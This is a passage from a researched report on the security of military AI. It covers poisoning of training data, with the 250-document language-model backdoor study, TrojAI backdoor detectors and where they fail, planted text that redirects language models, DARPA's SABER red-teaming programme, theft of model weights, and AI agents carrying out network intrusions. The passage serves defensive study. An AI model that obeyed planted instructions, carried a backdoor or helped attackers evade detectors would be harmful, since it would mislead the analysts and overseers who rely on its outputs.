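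The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers would catch a school listed with a hospital's coordinates more easily than an old barracks that has since become a school. Staff would also need a reliable way to remove every false entry before the list reached a pilot. Planted errors could still show what reviewers miss when the software gives no warning. The West Point experiment could not reveal these errors of omission.

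## How an enemy can corrupt what a model learns or reads

An enemy can also deliberately cause errors in a targeting model, sometimes without access to the model's computers. Russian soldiers and vehicles appear in much of the footage used to train Ukraine's image models, so Russia partly controls what those models learn from.

On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train drone software on the country's battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Ukrainian companies can use the data too. The collection holds millions of annotated frames, which are still images with the objects in them labelled. They come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Euromaidan Press headlined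 its report *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, describes clips of a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. Allies cannot easily collect such footage themselves, and *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that it gives Kyiv strategic leverage.

Partners train their models on a platform that the ministry set up in early 2026, without direct access to the sensitive databases. This makes it harder for a partner to leak the footage or alter the originals. It may also make it harder to check the labels, in which case an allied company has to trust Ukraine's checks. The ministry's announcement gives no details of those checks or of who does the labelling.

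The same data train the models that identify ground and air targets in Delta, the system Ukrainian forces use to share a live picture of the battlefield. A bad batch of labels could therefore affect Ukrainian units and several allied products at once.

In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that someone had used a hacked defence ministry email account to send Delta's users false instructions to update their security certificates. The instructions linked to software that stole files and browser data. The attackers apparently wanted information and did not try to change what Delta's models learned. But attackers could also use a stolen login to change what the models learn if its owner is allowed to upload or label footage.

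### Why the pipeline stays open

The battlefield in Ukraine changes constantly, so engineers can't check a model once and then lock it against changes. For example, Russian crews have welded metal cages over their tanks, and a detector that has only seen bare tanks may miss the caged ones. The ministry says it updates its data continuously, and the American team behind Maven has described testing its models every 90 days.

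Every update brings in new footage, new labels and often new software, which gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the model. If poisoned material had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of getting through the checks on any one update, then with four updates a year, the chance of at least one bad update in three years would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. Updating half as often would cut this to 11 per cent, but the model would spend more time out of date, and an outdated model makes mistakes even when nobody has attacked it.

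If engineers train each new version of a model on the whole archive of old data, a poisoned batch can affect every later version until someone finds and removes it.

### Poisoned data, decoys and planted text

Data poisoning, decoys and planted text can all produce a wrong answer on an analyst's screen, but they need different remedies.

| | Data poisoning | Decoys and disguises | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
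| What the enemy changes | Images, documents or labels used in training | The objects in front of the camera | A document that a language model will read |
| Does the model itself change? | Yes | No | No |
| An example | A model learns to call a launcher a lorry when a certain mark is on its roof | A wooden launcher in a field | A false report about who uses a warehouse |
| What may help | Removing the data and retraining | A second sensor, and new footage for the next update | Tracing each claim to its source, and limiting what the model can do |

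Crude poisoning makes a model worse overall, which ordinary testing should reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the chosen trigger appears. A detector with the backdoor described in the table would find every launcher in a test set that contained no marked roofs.

Decoys are much older than AI. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers to draw Russian cruise missiles, and these fooled people. Some disguises work only on software. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, cites a well-known 2017 experiment in which stickers on a real stop sign made an image model read it as a different sign. A driver would still have recognised it. An analyst who looks at the picture can catch this kind of trick, but nobody looks at most of the pictures. (An enemy who has stolen a model's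 weights can also try out disguises on it in private.)

Decoys can poison a model's training data. If a drone films a wooden launcher and an annotator labels it "launcher", the next version of the model is trained on the wrong label. Bastian's diagram of the weak points in a military AI system includes an enemy who manipulates the environment to poison training data. This kind of attack leaves no trace in computer logs, because the footage is genuine and the annotator is honest. Annotators could catch some of the decoys if they waited for later evidence, such as a close-up of the wreck.

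A language model receives the analyst's question, the instructions and the retrieved passages as one long text, and planted text exploits this. The model has no fully reliable way to distinguish its operators' instructions from a sentence in a captured document that is worded like one. It may follow that sentence, for instance by leaving a report out of its summary. The planted text may instead contain only a false claim, which the model repeats as fact.

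Armies have long planted false reports for each other's analysts. When a language model reads the reports first, the analyst may never see the original, and so may never notice that its source is odd. An intelligence service also can't keep enemy text out of its files, because intercepts and captured documents are mostly written by the enemy.

A few planted passages can be enough, even in a large store. Ten passages in a store of a million are 0.001 per cent of the total, but if the search keeps only ten passages for each question and these ten score highest, they are all the model reads. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites research that attacked language-model agents in this general way, through their memory or knowledge bases.

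The harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it only drafts a summary, a person can still catch the error, but an agent that can edit a target list could add the error to it without anyone checking. Limiting permissions is therefore a better defence than telling the model to ignore suspicious text, although armies can do both. NIST, the American standards institute, says tests of such systems must keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to each target and its defences. It favours competitions in which people try to break real systems.

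### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a large language model's training data to poison it. One earlier study used 0.1 per cent. This assumption was reassuring because larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to control more text to poison them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Half the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double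 that amount. The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each next word is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally.

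The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the table shows what share of the training text this was and how many documents an attacker would have needed if the 0.1 per cent assumption had been right.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed at 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
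| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

For the largest model, the poisoned share of the training text was 0.00016 per cent, or about one token in 620,000. The attacker's work stayed the same while the amount of clean text grew almost 22-fold. Collecting more text may even make an attack easier, because it gives the attacker more places to plant a document and the developer more material to check.

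Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and gave it a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. In the second, they fine-tuned finished models, giving them a shorter round of extra training for a particular purpose. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the backdoor worked.

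### How far the result reaches

The backdoors in the models trained from scratch made them produce gibberish, which is harmless in itself. An analyst would notice it at once, although it could still put a system out of action at a bad moment. The fine-tuned models learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared, which is worse. None of the experiments taught a model anything as subtle as leaving one unit out of an intelligence summary, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

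The researchers also did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. Earlier studies are inconclusive on this. In the German-switching experiment, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly and by different amounts in different runs. The largest model in the study was far smaller than today's leading ones, so applying the constant number to the models that intelligence agencies use is an extrapolation.

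The result concerns language models, so the figure of 250 poisoned documents can't be assumed to hold for Maven's or Delta's image detectors. Detectors learn from labelled pictures, usually far fewer than the documents used to train a language model, and a poisoned picture may affect training more or less than a poisoned document. In a collection of a million frames, 250 would be 0.025 per cent, and one annotator could probably label that many in a day. No comparable experiment on military detectors appears to be public.

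An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. This is easiest with text and images from the public web, which developers of large models collect in huge amounts. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the NSA and other American and allied security agencies, warns that some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and that whoever buys a lapsed address controls what later users download. It puts the cost of an effective attack on one large image collection at as little as $60. An army that builds its own detector can avoid such collections. It has much less choice with a language model, because a commercial supplier will have trained the model long before the army sees it.

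### How well TrojAI's detectors found backdoors

An army that can't inspect a model's training data can still inspect the finished model. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to find out how well this works. Test teams built collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart. The programme covered image recognition, text, game-playing agents and cybersecurity. Its final report is dated 23 January 2026.

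Two methods did best at detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models if there are similar models to compare with, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to find an input that would produce it. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

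Detectors of backdoors in language models may be less accurate when the backdoor's trigger is less reliable. In one round of testing, the best detectors from four teams each had a perfect score of 1.0. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Every trigger in that round worked at least 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones. Still, a real attacker might well accept a less reliable trigger if it made the backdoor harder to find.

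How useful a weak trigger is depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose one works in 30 per cent of frames, independently each time. Over ten frames it would cause at least one false "launcher" label with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. It would almost never hide a real launcher in all ten. Weak backdoors may therefore be more dangerous as a way of creating false targets than as camouflage. (Errors in successive frames tend to go together, so the real difference would be smaller.)

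Models that nobody has tampered with often learn accidental shortcuts, such as expecting grass around cows. These shortcuts behave much like backdoors and set off false alarms about sabotage. In an exploratory test of a model that classified places in overhead images, performance on military facilities was significantly different for images taken between eight and nine in the morning than for images from the rest of the day, though nobody had planted this quirk. An enemy who discovered such a quirk could exploit it, so a false alarm may still point to a real weakness.

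Real backdoors are presumably rare, so most of the models a detector flags may be false alarms. The same problem arises in searching a large town for a few rocket depots. Treating every flagged model would not ensure safety, because completely removing a backdoor is, according to Reese and colleagues, an unsolved scientific problem. The available treatments weaken a backdoor but cannot guarantee that it is gone.

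The detectors also tended to depend on the conditions of the round they were built for. Combining detectors from different teams improved results on the test data, but the gains did not always carry over to other data. The report lists models above seven billion parameters among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all, and it calls traditional detection methods obsolete for the largest language models. An intelligence agency that buys one of these models today can scan it, but a clean result would be weak evidence that nobody had tampered with the model.

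### What SABER tests on military systems

TrojAI's models ran on test computers. SABER, a programme at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), is meant to attack AI systems in the field. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. An enemy has to cope with weather, distance, movement and several sensors at once, so laboratory results may exaggerate the danger. They could also understate it, since an enemy can combine a physical disguise with jamming and a break-in.

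DARPA's SABER programme plans to have a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attack two existing systems over 24 months. The team will try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in the first exercise and to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions in the second. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the programme "will test poisoned data pipelines", but doesn't guarantee that the other side will retrain its model on the poisoned data. The red team will get different amounts of information about the system in different tests, which should help show how much secrecy protects it.

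Bastian, who manages the programme, gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (a*P* + b*T* + c*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour averages 8 under attack, so *P* is 0.4. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2.5. If the team then prepares the same attack faster and *T* falls to 0.2, *R* rises to 3.3, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The goal for the last experiment in each exercise is a 40 per cent rise in *R*. Since faster preparation alone can raise *R*, a reader would need to see *P* separately to know whether the attacks had become more damaging.

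SABER does not cover language models or defences, though the red team will share what it learns. The vehicle and the drone are autonomous systems rather than headquarters software, but they rely on models that interpret camera images, as Maven's detectors do. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract under the programme, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

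No army or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an enemy poisoned one of its models. DARPA's *SABER* page makes the stronger claim that such attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, because armies have fielded these models since 2017. But poisoning is more likely to go unnoticed or unreported than a bombing or a computer virus. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, a model that misses a launcher may just be out of date rather than poisoned, and an army that found a poisoned model would have good reasons to keep quiet.

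### What defenders can do

The fullest official advice is the May 2025 guidance on AI data security, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued with agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Much of it concerns provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The agencies recommend cryptographic hashes, short codes that are calculated from a file and change if anyone alters it. They also recommend that each person who revises a dataset sign the revision digitally, and that changes be kept in a log that people can add to but not rewrite. If the database fails its check before a training run, they advise engineers to stop and audit it.

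These measures would make it much harder for an intruder to alter Ukraine's archive unnoticed, and would let engineers find everything a compromised account had touched. But a signature only shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If an honest annotator mistook a wooden decoy for a real launcher in genuine drone footage, the file would still pass every check.

The NSA and its partners also call for new tests whenever new data enter a model. The usual test on held-out images should catch crude poisoning, but it will probably miss a backdoor. If the trigger happens to appear in only one of 10,000 test images, a model that would otherwise get 9,500 right gets 9,499, and nobody will notice. Testers could add images with unusual paint, stickers or cages, though they would have to guess which trigger the enemy had chosen. Keeping the test images away from the people who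 supply the training data also helps, because a poisoner who has seen the test can design the attack to pass it.

Two other pieces of the advice seem doubtful in a war. The agencies suggest that if a model gets worse slowly, the world has probably changed, while a sudden change probably means an attack. But a new kind of camouflage can make a detector worse overnight without any tampering, and a backdoor may cause no visible change at all.

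They also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, if there are few of them. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, mixing in more clean data barely helped. Training on clean data afterwards did weaken a backdoor, so when the clean data is used may matter more than its proportion. Image detectors could behave differently, but relying on added clean data to protect them would be unwise until someone tests this.

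Comparing separately trained models is more promising, and the guidance recommends that too. If two detectors were trained on different footage, an enemy who poisoned one probably did not poison the other in the same way, so the two should disagree when the trigger appears. But they will also disagree because of ordinary errors. If there are only two possible labels, and the detectors each label 95 per cent of vehicles correctly with independent errors, they will disagree on about 9.5 per cent of vehicles. For 10,000 vehicles a day, that is 950 disagreements. One analyst spending 20 seconds on each could check them all in a little over five hours, and would do best to look for something they have in common, such as the same mark on every roof.

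The comparison works only if the models are separate. Two companies that both train on the Ukrainian platform could end up with the same backdoor, and so could two that start from the same public model. An ally could keep one detector that has never been trained on Ukrainian footage. It would probably be worse at recognising Russian vehicles, but it would only need to flag frames for a second look.

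## The US Army's warning about its own command software, and the theft of models

Comparing two detectors offers little protection if an intruder can get into the computers that run both. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the US Army's chief technology officer, warned in an internal memo that an enemy might get into the Army's new command software and stay there unnoticed.

The software was a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is meant to replace separate programs for artillery, supplies and airspace with one shared set of data. The Army says in DVIDS's *Army leaders* that NGC2 shortens the kill chain, letting soldiers attack more targets in less time. Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

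### What the memo found

Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. Some applications from outside companies had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that the Army still had to assess.

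The number of flaws is a poor measure of danger, because code scanners often report weaknesses that no attacker could reach. Two hundred unassessed findings may include several serious ones or none. The missing log is more worrying, because without it the Army would have had trouble catching an intruder or working out afterwards what the intruder had read or changed. The same is true of a disloyal soldier with an ordinary login, who would not have needed to exploit a flaw.

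Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli complaining of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Anduril had boasted that a prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract.

### The replies, and what later tests found

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing vulnerabilities. In a later version of the Reuters story, carried by The Sunday Guardian, he said the fixes had taken days or weeks, although one application still had vulnerabilities. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may well be true, but Chiulli's warning concerned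 the whole system and the applications it hosted, and a secure component gives little protection if the system around it lets every user open everything.

The Army's reply is plausible, because the Army tests prototypes to find faults, and engineers know how to add access rules and logs. But the Army does not appear to have published a second assessment that goes through the faults one by one. The Government Accountability Office's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes an Army evaluation of an exercise held in January and February 2026. The evaluators reported progress in every part of NGC2 but left a review of system vulnerabilities to later exercises.

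Army Cyber Command also carried out cyber defence assessments alongside the tests, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). NGC2 had more than 40 applications by July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers took it into the Mojave Desert. Joe Welch, who is in charge of modernising the Army's command systems, said each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and quarantined it automatically. This suggests that the Army can now see at least some of what happens inside the system. The officer who described the incident did not say whether the application had been compromised. If it was harmless, the quarantine took a working tool away from soldiers during an exercise, which would be a serious problem in battle.

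In the desert, equipment overheated, connections dropped and some applications lacked data, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and some kept whiteboard maps as a backup. Most of the reported problems were unrelated to hacking.

Commanders also got the companies to change the login. Troops had been typing long passwords with combat gloves on in moving vehicles. Now they log in once, and other controls run in the background. This is a reasonable trade, but those controls now matter more if an enemy captures an unlocked tablet.

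The Army is now rolling out the system more widely. III Armored Corps began receiving the system's communications equipment and servers in September (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Each new application adds more code to check and another supplier whose computers an attacker could use to get into the system.

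### What an intruder gains from each kind of access

| Access | What the intruder gains | What the staff may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading target lists | Warning of which sites to empty or defend, and clues to how the other side found them | Often nothing |
| Altering records | A strike on the wrong place, or protection for the right one | An odd entry that looks like an old mistake |
| Altering a model update | The same error in every unit that installs it | A small change in performance |
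| Copying model weights | A private copy to study | Often nothing, since the original still works |

An intruder who reads the target list without changing it can still affect who dies. Suppose the enemy learns that the warehouse in the port town is on tomorrow's list and moves the rockets out overnight. The bomb then destroys a furniture showroom, and the side that dropped it loses its chance to hit the rockets.

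In Minab, an entry that described a school as a naval facility passed through the whole process without any enemy interference. An intruder who can edit records would only have to produce a similar entry, perhaps by restoring an old version that an analyst had corrected.

Digital signatures would not expose a corrupted model update if the intruder had got into the training computers before the developers signed it.

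Someone who steals a detection model's weights can photograph a disguised launcher, run the picture through the model, and adjust the disguise until the model no longer detects the launcher. The model's owner does not see these attempts. Someone who steals a language model can question it as often as they like without the supplier monitoring them, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

### Why a quiet change can do more harm than an outage

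Staff notice when a system goes down and can switch to radios and whiteboards, but they keep trusting and using a system that has been changed without their knowledge.

The hypothetical detector from the discussion of Project Maven found 75 of 100 vehicles at a threshold of 0.5 and drew 75 false boxes. An intruder could raise the threshold to 0.8 by changing a single number. The detector would then miss 60 vehicles instead of 25, but the false boxes would fall from 75 to 10. Analysts would see a cleaner screen and might well think the latest update had improved the model.

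The harm continues after someone discovers the change, which is why the missing log in the NGC2 prototype mattered so much. A staff that finds one falsified entry in a database of 10,000 and has no log has to doubt all of them. At ten minutes each, rechecking the entries would take about 1,670 hours, or more than ten days for 20 people working eight-hour shifts. If a reliable log showed that the intruder had touched only 40 entries, one person could recheck them in under seven hours.

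An outage can still be worse than a quiet change, for instance when missiles are in the air and a crew has seconds to respond. It is also easier to cause, because an intruder has to understand the database or the model to make a useful quiet change, and each edit risks discovery. Many spies would probably rather keep reading the data than alter it. No confirmed case of an enemy altering an American target record appears to be public.

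### RAND's five security levels

The best-known framework for protecting a model's weights is a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarized it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the study identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one. The methods include stealing a password, exploiting an unknown software flaw, bribing an employee, tampering with hardware before delivery and walking into the building.

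The study then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy victims | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
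| 4 | A leading state's cyber service in a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An attacker needs only one of the 38 routes to work, so defenders have to deal with all of them. If each route had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of working in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32 per cent. Completely blocking half of the routes would still leave a chance of about 17 per cent.

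The framework suits companies better than armies. One of its main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems. But an army wants models near the front, where links to headquarters fail, and III Armored Corps' new equipment includes servers that process data there. The models may also be small. A detector with 50 million weights of four bytes each is a 200-megabyte file, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A language model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each is 140 gigabytes and would take about three hours to send at 100 megabits a second, so a limit on outgoing data could stop or expose the theft.

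The levels also measure protection against theft and do not directly cover tampering. A laboratory could make its weights very hard to copy and still train them on poisoned data. Access controls and logs help against both theft and tampering, but a high rating would not show that a model is free of tampering.

### Where laboratories and military networks stand

No leading AI company appears to have published an independent rating on RAND's scale. In a follow-up study on protecting the methods used to build models, RAND says the measures needed at the lower levels are close to good industry practice, and that most leading developers "might already be implementing" them. This cautious guess doesn't cover the upper levels, which are meant to stop states. Anthropic said in 2025 that its stricter security standard was not designed to withstand the most sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind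 uses RAND's levels to set security goals for its models, but these goals don't show what protection is in place.

Military networks have no public rating either. If the NGC2 prototype of September 2025 had held model weights worth stealing, it would probably have failed to meet level 3, which covers insider threats.

A more recent case is the reported breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported on 27 November 2026 that the break-in could jeopardise tactical, personnel and logistics data. The attackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which manages the rest of the platform. TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack* adds that some of the platform's applications store air defence radar data or track bombs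 and rockets at more than 200 sites. Technicians reportedly discovered the intrusion in October while preparing an upgrade. The clean-up then delayed patches for other serious flaws, which would have left the system weaker for a time even if the intruders had changed nothing.

The sources are anonymous, and the Air Force has neither confirmed nor denied the breach. Nobody has reported who was behind it, how long they had access or whether they took anything. None of the accounts mentions AI models on the platform. TechRadar also mentions a recent breach, apparently by Chinese hackers, of an unclassified analysis system that the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency use.

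The Pentagon's main remedy is zero trust, in which a network keeps checking users after they log in and limits each one to what they need. Every service has to meet a basic standard across 91 areas of activity by September 2027. Chiulli's memo described nearly the opposite of zero trust. But Cloud One, which was reportedly breached, already used a zero-trust design, according to UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust*. Whoever controls the control plane may be able to change the rules that the checks enforce.

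### Attackers with AI models

The staffing and budget figures in RAND's table date from 2024, and AI models may since have made such operations cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI agents can attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about two working days to do the same.

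GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same budget. Agents completed more steps when the institute gave them more tokens. In April the institute reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to finish all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

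Ten attempts are a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. At 10 per cent, 20 independent attempts would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

The simulation was easier than a well-guarded network. It had no active defenders, and the agents paid no penalty for setting off alarms, which in practice might end an attack at the third step. Taking over an ordinary company network is also different from crossing into a classified one with no internet connection. The results are good evidence that models can now do much of an intruder's routine work, but weak evidence that they could steal a laboratory's weights. The danger is no longer confined to simulations, however, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a public store of models, in July 2026.

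If a model can do two days of expert work for the price of its tokens, someone with $10,000 may be able to attempt what once needed a team. A network that qualified for level 3 in 2024 might not qualify now, even if nobody has changed it.

Defenders are using the same tools. Army Cyber Command began building a workforce of AI agents in April, and its commander says people still check all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, argues that defenders can't move fast enough unless those networks share a standard design (Harper, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, 2026). A standard design makes networks easier to patch and monitor, but any flaw in it would be present in all of them.

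### What American law and purchasing rules require

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains three main provisions on the security of military AI.

Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA requires a department-wide Pentagon policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover model tampering, data leaks, planted instructions and prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon had until 31 August 2026 to report to Congress on the threats and its countermeasures, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The report does not appear to be public.

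Section 1513 requires a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI that the Pentagon buys from contractors, with requirements set by weighing costs against benefits. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, likens it to the existing certification scheme for defence contractors' computer networks. This is the provision most likely to affect the theft of model weights, because the companies that train the models usually hold the weights too. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* connects it to the Maven Smart System, arguing that licensing the platform from Palantir gives the Army less reason to develop its own expertise, and so to understand the risks.

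Section 1533 creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to assess AI models across the department. That officer's responsible-AI office was already short of staff. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the team was due by June 2026, and its assessment framework, which must include security requirements, is due by June 2027. Lawfare suggests that the Pentagon may carry out Section 1533 with less emphasis on safety than the text implies, but sees cybersecurity as an area where Congress and the defence secretary agree.

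The December 2025 version of the bill would also have withheld half of NGC2's development money until the Army reported on the programme, according to The Washington Times (2025).

New rules would not have prevented some of the faults the memo described. The Army already had a security assessment for applications, but the prototype hosted some that had not been through it. Access controls and logs are also standard requirements for secure software, with or without AI.

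The gaps are larger for the parts found only in AI systems. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main set of rules for buying software, which the Army uses for most of NGC2's software. They invented two programmes, one with AI and one without, and took both through the planning stage. They checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance at each point where officials would have to write a document or make a decision.

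The rules covered frequent updates and general cybersecurity well. They gave weak guidance or none on where training data comes from, how to trace a model to the data and settings that produced it, when to retrain it, and what to do when its performance declines. Some guidance on these points exists in separate documents, but each programme office has to find it and decide how to apply it. An office could therefore follow the main instructions and still accept a detector without a record of who labelled its images.

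This was an exercise on paper, using policies collected in November 2025, so it shows that officials could miss these questions but not how often they do. Experienced offices may already ask suppliers for the missing records, and the frameworks due under the 2026 act could fill some of the gaps. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the documents that programmes already have to write. They also call for an "AI bill of materials" listing a model's datasets and training settings as well as its code, because model weights can carry a backdoor from a supplier into a fielded system.

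For fiscal year 2027, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with a framework for deploying models rapidly. The two could conflict if staff under pressure to field a model quickly must also report its flaws.

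## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A military can also lose access to a model because of a dispute with its supplier. On 27 February 2026, the day before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, the language model then built into the Maven Smart System. The military kept using Claude during the war while officials looked for replacements.

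The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin drew on emails, government memos and sworn statements from both sides. Most of the technical facts come from Anthropic's staff, but the government did not contest them, though it had strong reason to.

### From classified networks to an ultimatum

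American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic said that June that it was the first company to put a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) on classified government networks. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting the company before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

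In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for general office work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

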